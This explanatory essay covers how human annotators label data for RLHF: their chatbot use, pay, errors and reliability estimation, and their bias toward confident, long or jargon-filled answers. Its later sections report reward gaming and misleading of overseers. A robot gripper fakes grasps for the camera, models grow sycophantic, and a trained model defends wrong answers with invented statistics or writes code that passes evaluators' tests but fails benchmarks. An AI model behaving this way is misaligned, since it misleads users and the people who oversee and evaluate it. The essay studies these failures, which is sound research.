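Scale advised the programme's supervisors to check submissions with ZeroGPT, a tool that estimates whether a chatbot wrote a text. Workers were already using language models for ordinary online piecework. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, to summarise medical abstracts. They estimated from keystroke records and a text classifier that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model.

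*Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (2023), a larger follow-up to a study with a small sample, estimated that about 30% of workers used a language model on a summarising task with no rule against it. Asking workers not to use one and making it harder, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut the rate by about half.

Both measurements cover early chatbots and general workers, so neither gives a rate for professionals on today's specialist platforms. The evidence about professionals is anecdotal. The retail expert Dzieza interviewed had to write requests that would make a model fail. When her time limit shrank, she asked ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot to help her write them. She then asked another chatbot whether the result sounded machine-written and, if it did, to make it sound more human. Detection tools will probably miss some text like this.

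Chatbot use also weakens a developer's other checks. Suppose three annotators judge the lisinopril pair separately, but all ask the same chatbot, which wrongly tells them that the drugs don't interact. The developer will see three people agree, but a majority vote won't catch the error because their judgments weren't independent.

### Google's rule against skipping

Asking annotators to skip subjects they don't know is one of the cheapest controls. Until December 2024, Google's raters at GlobalLogic were told to skip any prompt that needed critical expertise they lacked, for example in coding or mathematics.

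Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* quotes new guidance that TechCrunch then obtained: "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge." Raters were to judge the parts they understood and note that they lacked knowledge of the field. They could still skip a prompt if much of the information was missing or if it contained harmful content that required a special consent form. One contractor objected that the point of skipping had been to pass the task to someone better qualified.

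Google replied that raters also give useful feedback on style and format. It said their ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but, in aggregate, help it measure how well its systems work. A spokesperson added that the change shouldn't necessarily affect Gemini's accuracy, because raters were judging only what they understood.

A rater with no medical training can tell whether an answer about heart disease is clear and well organised. The rule is defensible if Google uses the raters' notes to keep these judgements separate from judgements of accuracy. It becomes risky if Google combines the ratings into one score. Answer A about lisinopril is short, direct and easy to read, so a rater who judged only those qualities could give it high marks. Even if Google never trains on the ratings, they can mislead its staff about which version of a model is better.

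### The move to specialists

*Feeding the machine* gives the basic reason for hiring specialists: only someone with medical training can judge whether medical advice is good. As chatbots improved, fewer of their errors were obvious to general readers. In September 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI laid off about 500 generalist annotators, whom it calls tutors, and announced that it would increase its number of specialist tutors tenfold.

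Vendors now compete on the credentials of their workers. Surge AI, a rival to Scale, advertises Supreme Court litigators and McKinsey principals. Scale claims a network of more than 700,000 people with degrees. Investors have valued Surge at $25 billion and Mercor at $10 billion, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026). These figures don't measure how accurate the labels are.

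Pay varies widely even within one company. In January 2026 Fortune found Mercor listings from $10 an hour for bilingual experts to $150 for finance experts. The company claimed an average of $86 on its website. Four months earlier, its chief executive, Brendan Foody, had put the average at $95, according to Business Insider. The rate on the video-tagging project fell from $21 to $16, and some of the project's workers who spoke to Business Insider had earned up to $60 on other Mercor projects.

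| Work | Hourly pay | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| General comparisons for HREF | $16 | Lyu and colleagues |
| Mercor, bilingual experts | from $10 | Job listings seen by Fortune |
| Mercor, finance experts | up to $150 | Job listings seen by Fortune |
| Mercor, video tagging | $21, later $16 | Workers' accounts |
| Mercor, average of all work | $86 to $95 | The company's own claims |

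The video-tagging project shows that a company known for its experts also sells routine work. A developer that buys from such a vendor needs to know who labelled its own data, because it can't infer this from the credentials of the whole network.

Even well-paid annotators may not get steady work. Mercor says it pays out about $2 million a day and that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. At $86 an hour, that comes to roughly five and a half hours per person per week, if the figures cover the same period and the daily payout is constant. Arends and Cleary found that another platform, Mindrift, advertised more than 5,770 "gigs" in about four months without promising any work. Specialists who work a few hours at a time, on projects that start and stop without warning, may know their subject well but have little chance to learn how a particular developer wants them to judge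 an answer.

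## How labelling errors pass into the trained model

A pharmacist working under a time limit may accidentally click the wrong response. An annotator who has never heard of the interaction between lisinopril and ibuprofen may choose the same response because it sounds right. Each adds one wrong label to the dataset, but accidental errors partly cancel out as the dataset grows, while errors from a shared belief accumulate.

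*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) distinguishes random from systematic error. Random error varies unpredictably from item to item, for example because a text is ambiguous or an annotator judges inconsistently. Systematic error departs from the intended answer in a consistent direction. Demonstrations and comparisons can contain both, but for comparisons the Bradley-Terry formula can be used to calculate how each affects the reward model.

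### Random error shrinks the score gap

Suppose that a share p of annotators would choose Answer B, the cautious answer about lisinopril and ibuprofen, if nobody slipped, and that accidents then flip a share e of the labels. A label for B is either a choice of B that survived or a choice of A that an accident reversed:

observed share for B = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = e + (1 − 2e)p

With p = 0.9 and e = 0.2, the observed share is 0.74. The loss is lowest when the gap between the two scores equals the log odds of the observed share, so the gap falls from log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 to log(0.74/0.26) = 1.05. Answer B still scores higher, because accidental flips can't reverse the order as long as they affect fewer than half the labels.

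| Labels flipped at random | Observed share for B | Score gap | Labels needed, relative to none flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 2.20 | 1 |
| 10% | 82% | 1.52 | 1.6 |
| 20% | 74% | 1.05 | 2.8 |
| 30% | 66% | 0.66 | 6.3 |
| 40% | 58% | 0.32 | 25 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | no number is enough |

The last column shows roughly how many times as many labels it takes to be equally certain which response annotators prefer. This number grows with the inverse square of the distance from an even split. At 20% noise the distance falls from 40 percentage points to 24, and (40/24)² is about 2.8. The approximation works best for close pairs and underestimates the labels needed for a pair as lopsided as this one. A majority of five clean labels favours B 99% of the time, and matching that takes 21 noisy labels.

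A smaller gap also weakens reinforcement learning. Suppose the SFT model gives each answer half the time and the drift penalty has a weight of 0.5. The best policy then gives Answer B 99% of the time with the clean gap and 89% with the noisy one. A developer could compensate by weakening the penalty, but noise doesn't shrink all gaps by the same factor. If every careful annotator rejected Answer A, 20% noise would still limit the gap to log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. A dangerous error that everyone recognises therefore has a gap only slightly larger than that of a 90–10 preference with the same noise.

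### Systematic error can reverse the order

Now suppose that 30% of the annotators are clinicians, who choose Answer B 95% of the time. The other 70% find Answer A's false mechanism plausible and choose B only 30% of the time. Answer B then wins

0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.495

or 49.5% of comparisons, and the reward model's best fit gives Answer A the higher score.

The gap is only 0.02, so chance decides the order in a small dataset. After 1,000 votes, Answer B would still be ahead about 36% of the time. After 10,000 votes that falls to about 16%, and after 100,000 to less than 0.1%. More data of the same kind therefore makes the reward model more likely to rank the wrong answer higher.

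The gap grows with fewer clinicians. If they make up 20% of the annotators, B wins 43% of comparisons and scores 0.28 lower than A. With a drift-penalty weight of 0.25, a policy that started by giving each answer half the time would end up giving B about 24% of the time.

If the non-clinicians instead knew nothing and guessed, they would choose B half the time, and B would win 63.5% of comparisons even with only 30% clinicians. Paying annotators who guess wastes money, but the clinicians' preference still shows in the data, and the result reverses only if many annotators share a wrong belief.

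The reward model in this example is correct by the usual statistical standard. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) describes the common assumption that each label is a random draw from the preferences of a whole population. Under that assumption, if 49.5% of annotators prefer B, a reward model that predicts 49.5% is accurate. However, the user who takes lisinopril needs to know which answer is true, and the labels measure only which answer annotators prefer.

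A share near 50% can also hide strong disagreement. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) gives the example of two people choosing between cups of coffee, one who likes it iced and one who likes it hot. Pooling their choices gives a near-even split for many pairs of cups, although each person has a strong preference. A reward model that assumes a single annotator can't capture this pattern. The coffee choices are a matter of taste, whereas only one group is right in the lisinopril example. Pooled labels would look much the same in both cases, so a developer might conclude that the lisinopril answers are about equally good.

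### What a majority vote can fix

A developer can buy several labels for each comparison and keep the majority's choice. If three annotators are independently right with probability a, the majority is right with probability

a³ + 3a²(1 − a)

because either all three are right or exactly two are.

| Each annotator is right | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| 72% | 81% | 86% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
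| 40% | 35% | 32% |

Voting amplifies whatever tendency the annotators have. If each is right 40% of the time, which could happen on questions where a misconception is common, a majority vote among three is right less often than a single annotator.

Stiennon and colleagues tried voting on the part of their summarisation data that several annotators had labelled. A single annotator's choice matched a researcher's 72% of the time, and the most common choice among three matched it 77% of the time. This is lower than the 81% in the table because the researchers were sometimes wrong too. They agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, as they would if each were independently right 84% of the time. Annotators who match such researchers 72% of the time would be right about 82% of the time. Three of them voting would be right 92% of the time and match a researcher on 78% of comparisons,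 close to the observed 77%. But the observed figure would also fit if annotators and researchers shared some misjudgements, in which case the vote would be less than 92% accurate.

The researchers still bought only one label for most comparisons, to cover as many as possible. That makes sense if most errors are random, since a reward model combines evidence from similar comparisons and so averages out some of those errors.

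Leaving out the annotators who agreed less often with others did not help, which may be because the researchers had already let the lowest performers go during the project. The weaker annotators who remained were probably still right more often than not. A label from someone who is right 65% of the time contains less information than one from someone who is right 85% of the time, but more than no label. The result is poor evidence that annotator quality doesn't matter, because it comes from a group that the researchers had already selected and trained, judging summaries of Reddit posts.

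### Experiments with deliberately wrong labels

Nobody knows exactly how many labels in public datasets are wrong, because most comparisons have no verified correct answer. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of labels are noisy in HH-RLHF, a widely used collection of human comparisons from Anthropic. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to judge short pairs from the same collection, and their choices matched the existing labels only 56% of the time.

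Many of these judgements were also easy to reverse. For four of each person's 20 pairs, Wu showed the person the response they had rejected, presented it as the one they had chosen and asked why it was better. In 91% of cases the person didn't object. One participant had chosen an answer that linked the name "morning star" to Venus. The participant then praised the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, as specific and accurate. A written reason can therefore be weak evidence of why an annotator chose a response.

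Wu measured the effect of wrong labels by training reward models of two sizes, 86 million and 2 billion parameters, on HH-RLHF's 160,800 training pairs. Before training, Wu swapped the preferred and rejected responses in 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the pairs. On an unchanged test set, the average gap between the two responses' scores halved when about 16% of the smaller model's training labels were swapped, and 33% of the larger model's. The formula for random error gives a similar figure, 19%, for a pair on which annotators split 90–10.

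Accuracy changed much less. With 10% of labels swapped, the smaller model's accuracy fell by less than one percentage point, and with 30% swapped it was still above 61%. Random error should have this effect, because it shrinks gaps without reversing most of them. A developer who tracked only accuracy would therefore hardly notice the errors.

The errors still made the reward models less useful. Wu had each model pick the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, then scored the picks with the reward model trained on unswapped labels. The more labels Wu had swapped, the less the picks improved on a random choice. With 50% of the labels swapped, the picks were no better than random, yet that model's own scores for them kept rising as it had more responses to choose from. The scoring model was trained on HH-RLHF's original labels, which contain errors too, so the test measures how far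 the picks depart from those labels, not from the truth.

The effect also depended on which pairs were mislabelled. When Wu swapped the labels only on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, the smaller model reversed its preference on 40% of test pairs. When Wu instead swapped the 30% with the largest gaps, the figure was 23%. This is worrying if it holds up, because annotators are most likely to err on close pairs. But the result is also surprising and needs replication, because the Bradley-Terry loss produces the largest updates when a label contradicts a clear difference.

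*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports smaller losses from a nominally higher rate of noise. It replaced some labels with arbitrary ones and tested the resulting models on RewardBench, a standard test of whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. About half of arbitrary labels are correct by chance, so replacing 50% of labels does roughly as much damage as swapping 25%.

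| Labels replaced at random | Approximate share that become wrong | RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 84.3% |
| 25% | 12.5% | 80.4% |
| 50% | 25% | 75.7% |
| 100% | 50% | 53.2% |

The second column assumes that the original labels were right.

Sun and colleagues simulated errors that become more likely as two responses get closer in quality. They used an existing reward model in place of people, and had it choose the better response with probability σ(s × d), where d is the difference in true quality and s is the simulated annotator's skill. By varying s, they produced datasets of 40,000 comparisons with between 5% and 38% of labels wrong. They had reward models trained on these datasets choose among 500 responses to each prompt. Bradley-Terry models did best when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong. Above that, ordinary classifiers, which look at one response at a time and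 predict whether it won, did better.

In this simulation, doubling an annotator's skill reduces errors exactly as much as doubling the spread in quality among the responses. If skill times spread equals 1, annotators label about 67% of pairs correctly, and if it equals 2, about 78%. A developer can therefore reduce random error by hiring better annotators or by showing them responses that differ more in quality, including responses to different prompts. But under Sun and colleagues' formula, annotators are always right at least half the time, so it can't represent annotators who are usually wrong, like the non-clinicians in the lisinopril example.

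*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) comes closer to testing systematic error, because the chance that a label is reversed in its experiments depends on features of the example, such as length. The accuracy of ordinary DPO fell sharply as the share of reversed labels rose. Accuracy fell less with a modified version that estimates how likely each label is to be reversed. However, the researchers introduced the reversals themselves, in a pattern that a model could learn from the text. An annotator's false belief about one class of drugs would be much harder to detect this way.

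### Estimating who is reliable

A majority vote gives every annotator the same weight. If a developer knew how often each one was right, it could weight their votes instead. Suppose annotator j is right with probability aⱼ, errors are independent, and neither response is favoured in advance. The log odds that B is better are then

sum over annotators of vⱼ × log(aⱼ/(1 − aⱼ))

where vⱼ is +1 for a vote for B and −1 for a vote for A. An annotator who is right 85% of the time has a weight of 1.73, and one who is right 65% of the time has a weight of 0.62. If the first votes for B and two of the second kind vote for A, the total is about 0.50, which gives B a 62% chance of being better despite losing the vote. Someone who guesses has a weight of zero. Someone who is right only 30% of the time has a negative weight, so that person's vote for A counts as evidence for B.

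Developers rarely know these accuracies, but Dawid and Skene showed in 1979 how to estimate them without an answer key. The method usually starts from the majority votes and repeats two steps:

1. Using the current estimates of each annotator's accuracy, calculate how likely each response is to be the better one.
2. Using those probabilities, recalculate how often each annotator was right.

Each round of estimates fits the observed labels at least as well as the last, and the process stops when the estimates settle. The full method estimates a separate error rate for each possible true answer, so it can also describe an annotator who calls too many pairs ties. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends it over majority voting when annotators make different kinds of error. A later method, GLAD, also accounts for item difficulty. It sets the chance of a correct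 label at σ(ability × easiness), so an error on a hard item lowers an annotator's estimated ability less than an error on an easy one.

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, applied the 1979 approach to language models. They estimated the reliability of 227 annotators, including some domain experts, who had judged 10,461 pairs in a dataset called MultiPref. They discarded pairs that the method classed as ties and, in training, gave more weight to pairs on which reliable annotators agreed. If the annotators were equally reliable, a pair that split them three to two counted a little over half as much as a unanimous one.

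The reliability scores averaged 0.65, while choosing at random among A, B and a tie would score about 0.33. The lowest scores mostly belonged to people who had labelled very few pairs, so they reflect a shortage of data more than poor judgement.

Training Llama 3 8B with DPO on the reweighted data raised its win rate against a GPT-4 model from 35.6% to 38.3% on AlpacaEval 2, an automatic test that adjusts for length. Removing the pairs annotators had felt least confident about raised it only to 36.1%. Most of the gain disappeared when the researchers kept the weighting but took the labels from a plain vote, so estimating reliability seems to help. But when the starting model was Qwen2.5 7B, the result on a harder test fell slightly, from 78.2% to 77.1%.

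Huang and colleagues ran the same experiment on Nvidia's HelpSteer2, which doesn't identify its annotators, so they treated all the labels in the same position on the list as one person's work. Ordinary DPO on this dataset lowered Llama 3 8B's score from 30.3% to 28.8%, while reweighting raised it to 31.8%. The method can apparently find useful differences even among these makeshift annotators, but a reliability score is hard to interpret when it may combine many people's work. The tests measure general helpfulness, so they can't confirm that the inferred labels were correct.

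### What reliability methods have to assume

Without known answers, a method can only compare annotators with one another. On the drug questions alone, where 20% of the annotators are clinicians, two descriptions fit the labels equally well. Either the clinicians are right 95% of the time and the others 30%, or the clinicians are right 5% of the time and the others 70%. Swapping the right and wrong answer to every question turns one description into the other without changing any labels. A method that starts from majority votes will tend to arrive at the second description, because the majority is usually wrong on these questions.

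Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, analyse this ambiguity for reward models. They multiply the score gap by a trust value for each annotator, so the chance of choosing B becomes σ(trust × gap). If the value becomes positive during training, the annotator's labels count as given. If it approaches zero, they hardly count, and if it becomes negative, the reward model learns the opposite of what the annotator chose. Unlike Dawid and Skene's method, this doesn't require several people to label the same pair.

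At the start of training, all scores are zero and every annotator has equal influence, so the larger side determines which way the scores begin to move. In simulations where most annotators were reliable, the method found the right direction about 99% of the time. The researchers say it needs this majority. On the drug questions, it would probably treat the non-clinicians as reliable and reverse the clinicians' labels.

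A real dataset also contains many everyday questions, on which both groups are mostly right. These questions would stop a method from reversing the clinicians' labels altogether, but they can also give everyone a high overall score. Two confident non-clinicians will then outvote one clinician on a drug question, because a single score per person doesn't record which subjects that person knows.

In *The Expertise Problem*, Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) modelled annotators whose reliability depends on the question as well as the person. They simulated four teachers, each reliable on different parts of a task, and used their comparisons to train two simple control policies. Sending each comparison to the teacher who knew most about it, instead of one picked at random, raised the average reward from 259 to 890 for a simulated walker and from 396 to 756 for balancing a pole on a cart. The averages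 come from five runs, and the pole results varied widely. The researchers gave the algorithm each teacher's areas of expertise, so the experiment estimates how much that knowledge helps but doesn't address how a developer could obtain it.

Other recent methods assume away the problem of sincere error. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) models an annotator as either fully committed or choosing at random. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, similarly estimate how attentive a chatbot's users are when they choose between responses from a stronger and a weaker model. In their formula, a user picks the stronger model's response with probability

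½ + η(μ − ½)

where μ is how often people prefer the stronger model and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1.

If a user picks the stronger model 60% of the time, the user may be fully attentive and people may prefer that model 60% of the time, or the user may be only 20% attentive and people may always prefer it. The labels alone aren't enough to tell which is true. Cai and Li assume that the preference rate, μ, is known, and suggest that engineers or language experts estimate it from a few tens of comparisons. With 50 comparisons, an estimate of 60% would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so it would often fail to rule out an even split. Because attentiveness can't be negative, a user who reads carefully but believes Answer A would appear merely inattentive.

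Hidden test items avoid these assumptions if they cover the right subject. On 20 drug comparisons with answers taken from prescribing labels, a clinician in the lisinopril example would get about 19 right and a non-clinician about six.

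## What annotators reward when they cannot judge the answer

The non-clinicians in the lisinopril example choose Answer A because its false mechanism sounds plausible. Experiments show that annotators who can't tell whether an answer is true often choose based on features they can see, such as a confident tone or extra detail. When a wrong answer has those features, the errors don't average out.

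### A gripper, a video game and copied sentences

In one of OpenAI's first experiments with comparisons, annotators watched a robot that was supposed to grasp objects. The robot learned to put its gripper between the camera and the object, so it only appeared to grasp it. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the picture, which helped annotators judge depth. Knowing more about robotics wouldn't have helped, because the original view didn't show how far away the gripper was.

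The Atari experiments from the same project gave annotators too little context. Christiano and colleagues gave contractors a one- or two-sentence description of each task, and the contractors answered the average question in three to five seconds. In the game Q*bert, a policy trained on 5,500 of their comparisons never got past the first level. A policy trained on comparisons generated from the game's true score eventually did nearly as well as ordinary reinforcement learning. The researchers suggest that clips of one or two seconds may be confusing in Q*bert, and they found that longer Atari clips were often easier to compare. They ran the human version only once, so chance may also partly explain the result.

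Judging by appearances can also help when the visible feature leads towards what the researchers want. In the racing game Enduro, a program that explores at random rarely passes another car, so it seldom earns any reward to learn from. Annotators tended to reward any visible progress towards passing, and the policy trained on their choices beat one trained on the game's score with a standard algorithm.

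In text summarisation, annotators rewarded a visible feature, copying. The main summarising models of Ziegler and colleagues copied whole sentences 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. Annotators preferred these summaries to ones written by people for 96% of posts and 84% of articles. They slightly preferred a simple copy of the first three sentences to the trained model's summary, choosing the copy for 55% of posts and 60% of articles.

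Copying did make the summaries accurate. The researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind and judged 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries accurate, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained only on human-written summaries. The instructions didn't penalise copying, but the researchers doubted that this alone explained such a strong preference over human summaries. They suspected that annotators were also using copying as a shortcut for judging quality, and that quality control had missed this. Anyone can judge a summary of a Reddit post, so the likely causes were incomplete instructions and haste more than a lack of knowledge.

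### Confident answers hide their errors

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether a confident tone makes annotators miss false statements. They used news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, and recruited native English speakers through Prolific.

The first experiment estimated how much each of ten kinds of error lowered annotators' ratings of a text's quality. One group of annotators looked for the errors in 900 texts, and a second group rated the overall quality of the same texts from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the rating most. False statements, and statements that misreported the material in the prompt, lowered it much less.

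The researchers also included responses written for a different prompt, to check that annotators were paying attention. Annotators rated these lower than the genuine response more than 97% of the time, so they were clearly reading. But they also marked more factual errors in them, even though changing the prompt doesn't affect whether a response's claims are true, and the instructions had told them to judge facts regardless of the prompt. Hosking and colleagues suspect that annotators form a first impression of a response and then let it influence every other judgement. If so, asking about accuracy separately may not get annotators to judge it independently.

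In the second experiment, the researchers used four style instructions for the models: respond cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic; respond with authority, as if very knowledgeable; use simple language; and use complex language. Annotators judged 1,500 of the resulting texts without seeing the instructions. To estimate the true error rates, the researchers carefully checked 300 examples for each kind of error themselves.

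The annotators found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was larger for assertive responses and smaller for cautious ones. The annotators also mistakenly reported more errors in cautious responses than in ordinary ones, whereas the researchers found fewer. Cautious responses tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be false.

Answer A on lisinopril begins "Yes, a week is fine", and Answer B begins "Possibly". An annotator who can't check either answer may therefore be more suspicious of Answer B, even though it is correct.

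Assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. Assertiveness may not have raised the ratings, since better responses may also sound more assured. The researchers also found that Llama 2, which Meta had trained on a large number of human comparisons, sounded more assertive than other models that annotators rated equally good. They call this finding preliminary because the models differed in many other ways.

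The main cause in these experiments was probably the effort of checking. Most people can verify a how-to guide or a product description if they take the time, but noticing that a model has refused a request is far easier. Annotators agreed with one another least about factual errors and most about refusals. The study's main weakness is that the researchers treated their own labels as the truth, though they acknowledge that these labels weren't strictly unbiased.

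### Longer wrong answers against shorter right ones

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) tested how annotators weigh accuracy against length and correct English. They chose 40 questions that the general public could answer, leaving out coding and mathematics. GPT-4 wrote 12 answers to each question, which the researchers reviewed and edited. Some answers were correct, and others contained factual errors, spelling mistakes or bad grammar. Each type came in two lengths, about 100 words and about 50.

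The factual errors could be obvious. On a question about dealing with stress, the answer with major errors recommended ten cups of coffee a day, at least five hours of Netflix and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga.

On Amazon Mechanical Turk, 377 workers in the United States compared the answers in pairs. They had to wait at least 20 seconds before submitting a choice, and they could declare a tie. The researchers started every version at 1,000 points and used the results to calculate Elo ratings, the system used for chess players.

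| Type of answer | About 100 words | About 50 words |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1091 | 970 |
| One minor factual error | 1074 | 1002 |
| Several minor factual errors | 1032 | 952 |
| Several major factual errors | 1025 | 937 |
| Spelling mistakes | 1041 | 941 |
| Grammatical mistakes | 1015 | 921 |

The expected score of answer A against answer B, with a tie counted as half a win, is

1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A)/400))

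A long answer with several major errors has an expected score of 58% against a short, correct answer and 41% against a long, correct one. On average, doubling the length raised the rating by about 90 points. Removing all major errors raised it by 66 points for long answers and 33 for short ones.

Careless clicking could explain part of this, because random choices pull all the ratings towards 1,000. It can't explain why longer answers won, since random choices wouldn't favour them. Wu and Aji note that the scoring criteria included the level of detail, so the instructions may have encouraged annotators to reward length.

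A lack of knowledge can't be the main cause, because nobody needs medical training to doubt the advice about coffee. The researchers concluded that annotators generally didn't check facts unless an error was glaring, and they penalised even some glaring errors only lightly. The crowd workers' results didn't improve significantly when the researchers asked them to judge accuracy, helpfulness and language separately. Twenty people with master's degrees penalised major errors more, but they judged only 200 pairs, and their degrees weren't in the subjects of the questions.

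### Flattery, jargon and padding

Agreement with the user is another feature that an annotator can see without checking any facts. A model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear is called sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues studied it in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues describe that study as showing that a model trained to be helpful became more sycophantic, and that people sometimes approve flawed answers of this kind. But in the part of the study with human judges, Sharma and colleagues had explicitly instructed the model to deceive. That part shows that sycophantic falsehoods can persuade people, not how often ordinary training produces them.

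Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested sycophancy, length, list formatting, jargon and vagueness. To get pairs of responses that differed in only one feature, they had GPT-4o rewrite a response to add the feature, for example by making it longer without changing anything else. GPT-4o then rewrote that version to remove the feature. The researchers compared the two rewritten versions so that any side effects of rewriting would appear in both.

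For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority decided. For every feature except vagueness, the judges were Prolific workers in the United States and Britain who had passed the site's test for AI tasks, and they had to explain each choice. The vagueness pairs answered questions about language-processing research that often needed specialist knowledge, so three of the researchers judged them. The team then compared the human judgments with the outputs of four reward models.

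People mostly disliked padding and jargon, choosing the longer version in 33.7% of pairs and the version with more jargon in 20.9%. The reward models scored the longer version higher in 60.1% of pairs and the version with more jargon higher in 47.5%. Only about 90 pairs per feature had a clear human winner, so each human figure has a margin of error of eight to ten percentage points, but the gaps are much larger than that. The reward models also scored vague responses higher about 61% of the time, far more often than people chose them.

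The reward models were closer to people overall on the other two features, lists and sycophancy. People and reward models both strongly preferred lists, which the reward models chose 89.5% of the time. People chose the sycophantic version about half the time, and the reward models chose it slightly less often. General-purpose language models that developers use as judges, including GPT-4o, chose the sycophantic version about 75% to 85% of the time.

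The result for length probably differs from Wu and Aji's because of what the extra words contained. Wu and Aji's longer answers had room for more advice, while Bharadwaj and colleagues had the model add length without adding anything else. Their pairs also weren't designed to contain false statements, so their study measured whether people like a feature when the content stays the same. Hosking and colleagues tested whether a feature stops people from noticing that the content is wrong, which jargon can do even to a person who dislikes it.

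To find out where the reward models got their preferences, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 comparisons from the collection on which all four had been trained. When only one of two responses was a list, annotators had preferred the list 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, they had preferred it 54.4% of the time, although people in the controlled test usually rejected jargon. The researchers attribute this to features occurring together in natural responses. A response with technical terms may also be better informed, and an annotator who prefers it for its content still produces a label that favours jargon.

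The Bradley-Terry loss shows how a slight tendency in the labels can become a firm rule. Suppose the reward model can't detect any other difference between the responses. The loss is then lowest when jargon adds

log(0.544/0.456) = 0.18

to a response's score. This is a small bonus, but if two responses are otherwise identical, the one with jargon now scores higher every time. The real reward models didn't go that far, presumably because they detected other differences too. For lists, the same calculation gives a bonus of 0.64. With a drift-penalty weight of 0.25, a policy that began by writing half its answers as lists would end by writing about 93% of them that way.

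Bharadwaj and colleagues partly corrected the reward models by training them on up to 1,500 new pairs in which the rejected response always had the unwanted feature. When they targeted length, jargon and vagueness together, the preference for longer responses fell from 60.1% to 45.2%, and the preference for jargon fell from 47.5% to just over 23%. Accuracy on RewardBench fell by about 0.9% on average. The method works when a developer knows which feature to penalise and can add it to a response. Answer A's fault is a false statement about two drugs, so penalising its length or tone wouldn't remove it.

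### When training makes wrong answers more convincing

These studies measured how annotators reacted to texts that researchers had prepared. Wen and colleagues instead tested whether reinforcement learning itself makes a model's mistakes harder to spot. They call this effect "U-Sophistry", where U stands for "unintended", because developers don't ask for it. The model doesn't have to intend to deceive either, since training reinforces whatever earns a high reward.

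They used two tasks with known correct answers:

- For question answering, the model read a question about a long passage, chose one of two answers and argued for its choice. Groups of three to five people had established the correct answers without a time limit.
- For programming, the model wrote a Python program to solve a problem. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test in a benchmark, which had 34 tests per problem on average.

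The question-answering model was a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, and the programming model was DeepSeek-Coder, at the same size. The researchers fine-tuned each on demonstrations and then applied reinforcement learning with PPO. For question answering, they tried two reward models. The general one learned from comparisons by Chatbot Arena users. The task-specific one learned from people's judgements, made without a time limit, of arguments about this kind of question.

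The researchers had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they observed how their evaluators worked. The evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests for each program, so the researchers rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with human judgements, compared with 0.63 between two people's judgements.

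For question answering, the researchers hired 35 native English speakers through Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. These evaluators had three minutes for each answer and could consult the passage. Ten computer science and electronic engineering students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could run their own tests. For both groups, the researchers had trained more people and dropped those who were careless or inaccurate. Evaluators earned more for correct judgements and didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after reinforcement learning.

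| Task and reward | Change in approval, percentage points | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering, general | +9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Question answering, task-specific | +6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Evaluators approved more outputs after reinforcement learning, but the models' correctness barely improved. With the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time, more often than if they had guessed at random. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so an increase in correct answers cannot explain the higher approval there.

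The evaluators' comments suggest that before reinforcement learning, the question-answering model often contradicted itself or gave irrelevant evidence when it defended a wrong answer, and that its arguments were more consistent afterwards. In one later case, it supported a wrong answer about open-access journals with invented economic statistics, and the evaluator gave the statistics as a reason for agreeing.

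The trained programming model wrote programs with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied more on tests. An evaluator accepted one of its wrong programs because it passed every test the evaluator wrote, though it passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The earlier model's wrong program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, but the evaluator caught it because it failed the first test they wrote.

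Wen and colleagues ruled out reduced effort and a few gullible evaluators as explanations for the result. Evaluators used the full three minutes per answer in both conditions, and they spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, 558 seconds against 540. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the task and reward. The statistical evidence is weakest for programming, with ten evaluators and a p-value of 0.049, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

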